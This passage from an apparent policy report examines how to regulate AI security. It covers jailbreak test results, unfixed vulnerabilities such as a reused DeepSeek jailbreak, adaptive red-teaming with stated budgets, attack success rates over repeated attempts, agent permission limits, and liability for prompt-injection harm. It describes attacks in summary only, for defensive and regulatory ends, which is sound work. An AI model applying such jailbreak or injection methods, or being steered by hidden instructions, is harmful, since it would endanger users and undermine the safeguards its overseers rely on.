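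Mistral, another signatory, came last in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The index also grades governance and research, so its ranking is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than FAR.AI's test.

Public records can also make a company look less secure than it is. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024, based on what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies mostly do not develop models, and others may keep good defences secret. The scores therefore measure public evidence, and a company can raise its score by publishing more without improving its defences.

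When a law like SB 53 holds companies to their own promises, a company can also make compliance easier by promising less, even if its models have become more dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments.

Some evidence suggests that duties could help if they made companies invest more in safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Davies attributes stronger safeguards to engineering work rather than to more intelligent models. In the data Davies presents, differences in capability account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks.

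### Do reported weaknesses lead to repairs?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluations of advanced models and judged that 179 described a significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Governments had responded to 40 of a larger group of 211 findings, but only one response was binding.

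The companies may have fixed more flaws than the figures show. Microsoft, for instance, fixed EchoLeak without describing what it had changed, and a developer may retrain a model after reading an outside report without saying so. But a regulator cannot count a fix as output if nobody outside the company can verify it.

Outsiders can sometimes see that a vulnerability has not been fixed. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Attackers with little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts in every area tested. DeepSeek had helped draft China's safety standard, so its role in rule-making did not indicate that its models were well protected.

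The largest documented gap between designers' test results and those of outsiders is for the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked. Such comparisons are harder for commercial products because the two sides often test different things. For instance, Anthropic's testers had looked for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, so the jailbreak that the government later learned of does not necessarily contradict their result.

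### How a study could isolate a duty's effect

Research on the effects of AI safety rules is mostly theoretical. A before-and-after comparison, like those suggested earlier for software patching, needs a similar group that the duty does not cover. American state laws don't provide one, because a developer usually sells the same model in every state. The EU's duties for the most capable models took effect in stages, with more time for older models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The older models could serve as a comparison group, but few companies have such models, and their old and new models may share filters.

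The rules for high-risk systems are more promising. They start in December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and in August 2028 for AI in Annex I products, such as toys, so for eight months Article 15 will bind only the first group of providers.

An independent laboratory could attack 400 products from each group in early 2027, using the same automated attacker and the same number of attempts, and record how many it breaks. It would repeat the test in July 2028 with both the original attacker and a newer one. Suppose the share of products the laboratory can break falls from 60% to 40% for Annex III and from 60% to 52% for Annex I. The estimated effect of the duty would then be 20 minus 8, or 12 percentage points. A third round in 2029 should show the Annex I products catching up.

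The study needs about 400 separately sampled products per group in each round. That gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, just small enough to detect that effect. With only 100, the margin would be about 19 points and the result would be inconclusive.

Several things could distort the estimate:

- Providers may improve their products before the deadline, so the first round has to come early.
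- Systems already on sale are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The laboratory should therefore record release dates and check whether firms rushed products out in November 2027.
- Products in both groups may use the same underlying model. If its developer strengthens it for Annex III customers, Annex I products also improve and the study underestimates the effect.
- The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start in the same month, so the study should compare products that are either all covered by that law or all outside it.

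### An illustrative calculation

Until such a study exists, a rough calculation can show which assumptions matter most. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose 60% of the expected harm from attacks runs through weaknesses that a duty covers. Providers responsible for 80% of that harm comply, and their fixes halve the attackers' success. The fall in harm is then

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24, or 24%

Even a perfect fix would reduce harm by only 48%, because the remaining harm comes from weaknesses the duty does not cover or from providers that do not comply.

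The calculation assumes that attackers carry on as before. If they adapt, the benefit shrinks:

| Change in the assumptions | Calculation | Fall in harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 | 24% |
| Compliant providers account for only half of the covered harm | 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 15% |
| Half of the blocked attacks succeed by another route | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 12% |
| The fix halves the success of each attempt, but attackers make 50 attempts | 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.072 | 3.5% |

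The last row assumes that a fix cuts the success rate per attempt from 10% to 5%. The chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 50 independent attempts then falls from 99.5% to 92.3%, a drop of about 7%. A regulator who looked only at the success rate per attempt would think the fix had halved the danger.

Attackers may also decide that the effort is no longer worthwhile. If half of those who could still succeed gave up, harm would fall by 36% instead of 24%. Account suspensions can have a similar effect by limiting the number of attempts. A better duty would therefore measure a fix's effect on a whole series of attempts, which matters more than its effect on a single one.

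### Adaptive tests with a stated budget

A duty could require testers to adapt their attacks to the defence, because tests with fixed attacks have repeatedly made weak defences look strong. It could also require testers to state how many attempts, how much computing power and what access they had.

Stating the budget also makes results comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the tests measure those quantities well. Suppose one company reports that 2% of single attempts succeed, and another counts a success if any of 50 attempts works. If their models were equally resistant and the attempts were independent, the second company would report about 64%. The researchers liken comparing such rates to comparing one medical treatment's two-year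 survival rate with another's three-year rate.

If a rule names a particular test, companies will prepare for it. A developer could train its model against the prescribed attacker and leave it vulnerable to others. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points to the deeper problem that passing one test guarantees little about a different attack. A car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because engineers understand the forces involved, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models. A regulator could limit the gaming by changing the attacker regularly and keeping some scenarios secret, though this would make results from different years harder to compare.

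The cost of adaptive tests also weighs more heavily on small firms. A €50,000 test would be a minor expense for a large developer but would take 5% of revenue from a firm with €1 million in revenue. Small firms often lack legal expertise as well, according to *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026). To reduce the burden, the model's developer could pay for testing the model, while a firm like the online shop tests only the tools and permissions it has added.

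### Deadlines for mitigation and retests after updates

DeepSeek's inherited jailbreak and the Belfer Center's 154 unanswered findings suggest that many weaknesses stay open because nobody has to respond by a set date. There is some evidence from ordinary software that deadlines would help, since organisations fixed flaws faster when the US government had listed them.

For a model, however, a deadline can reward a hasty filter that blocks only one wording of a jailbreak but also blocks many harmless requests. A two-stage deadline could reduce this problem. Within days, the developer would have to filter the attack, restrict access or explain why neither is necessary. It would then have several weeks to show that new variations of the attack also fail and that ordinary users can still do their work.

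Open-weight developers cannot meet a patching deadline for copies that people have already downloaded. A regulator could require them to publish a corrected version and a warning, but rules for these models mainly have to focus on testing before release, including tests in which attackers retrain the model. If no safeguard can survive retraining, a strict testing requirement amounts to a ban on publishing the weights of a dangerous model. Some people would welcome that, while others would object that it also takes the model away from researchers and small companies.

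Retesting after updates would reveal safeguards that an update has weakened and jailbreaks that a new model has inherited. But *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that repeating an exercise may not widen its coverage if the company assembles the team the same way. Mandatory retests could also discourage small, useful updates. A sensible rule would require a quick automated check after a minor change and a full adaptive test, with some new testers, after a major one.

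### Testers the developer does not control

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 developers' reports on their models and found that 68% were internal. Some outside evaluators received money from developers they helped to evaluate. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers largely decide what is evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays and what the public learns.

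Formal independence may not be enough to keep testers impartial. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that assessors who need access to a company's next model may feel pressure to soften their conclusions. A regulator could assign the testers and pay them from a levy on large developers, so that no company could punish an unwelcome result by hiring someone else. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed going further by placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories.

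The main obstacle to outside testing is that few people have the necessary skills, and many of them work for developers. Giving outsiders access to unreleased models also adds a way for secrets to leak. Requiring outside testing of every AI product would spread the available experts very thinly, so the requirement makes most sense for the most capable models and the most dangerous uses.

Martino Lena also suggests a less demanding step, a public classification of the choices behind safety claims. Companies could still choose freely, but regulators could compare their choices.

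### Limits on agents' permissions

Regulators could require the kind of permission limits described earlier, which still work when an attacker fools the model. An inspector can test them by trying a forbidden action, which is much easier than estimating how often a model follows untrusted instructions. Many small firms could also adopt these limits, since they require no retraining.

The main drawback of permission limits is that they make an agent less useful, as the tests of CaMeL and DRIFT showed. They also don't stop a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, because the harm is in the answer itself. Lawmakers would struggle to write a fixed list of forbidden actions, since an email assistant and a program that manages servers need different powers. A duty on companies to justify each permission and block the rest would last longer than a list, but an inattentive inspector could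 accept almost any justification.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay when an attack on its product harms someone. It directly rewards the company for preventing harm and lets it choose how, so the law does not have to change whenever attackers change their methods. In the theoretical model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), higher fines for accidents and subsidies for safety work both increase spending on safety.

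A victim of prompt injection may struggle to prove a case because they would have to show what the hidden instructions did and whether the fault lay with the model's developer, the firm that built the product or the user who approved the action. A small company may be unable to pay for a large loss, so liability beyond what it owns gives it little extra reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers can estimate the risk. An open-weight developer might also face claims over copies whose safeguards someone else has removed, unless the law excludes such claims.

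Lawmakers also have to decide which companies to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds, in a theoretical model, that weak requirements can backfire if they apply to the firms that adapt a general-purpose AI system but not to its developer. In the same model, suitable standards for both produce better results than no regulation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that safety requirements on the adapted products do not reduce anyone's investment, though overly strict rules might drive the developer out of the market. The two analyses rest on different assumptions, and neither uses data on an actual legal duty. Their only shared conclusion is that a rule's effect depends on how strict it is and how companies share the work.

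### Rules that can change

A detailed rule can become obsolete within a year, while a vague one lets companies decide what it means. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the same dilemma, in which acting too early may entrench ineffective rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. It presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy.

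FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use in their products. A company could then hardly argue that the standard is impossible to meet, and the standard could rise as common practice improves. But a defence that is routine for a large company with its own servers may be expensive for a small one and useless for a model that people download. If regulators always waited for common practice, developers would also have a reason not to introduce a costly defence that might later become compulsory.
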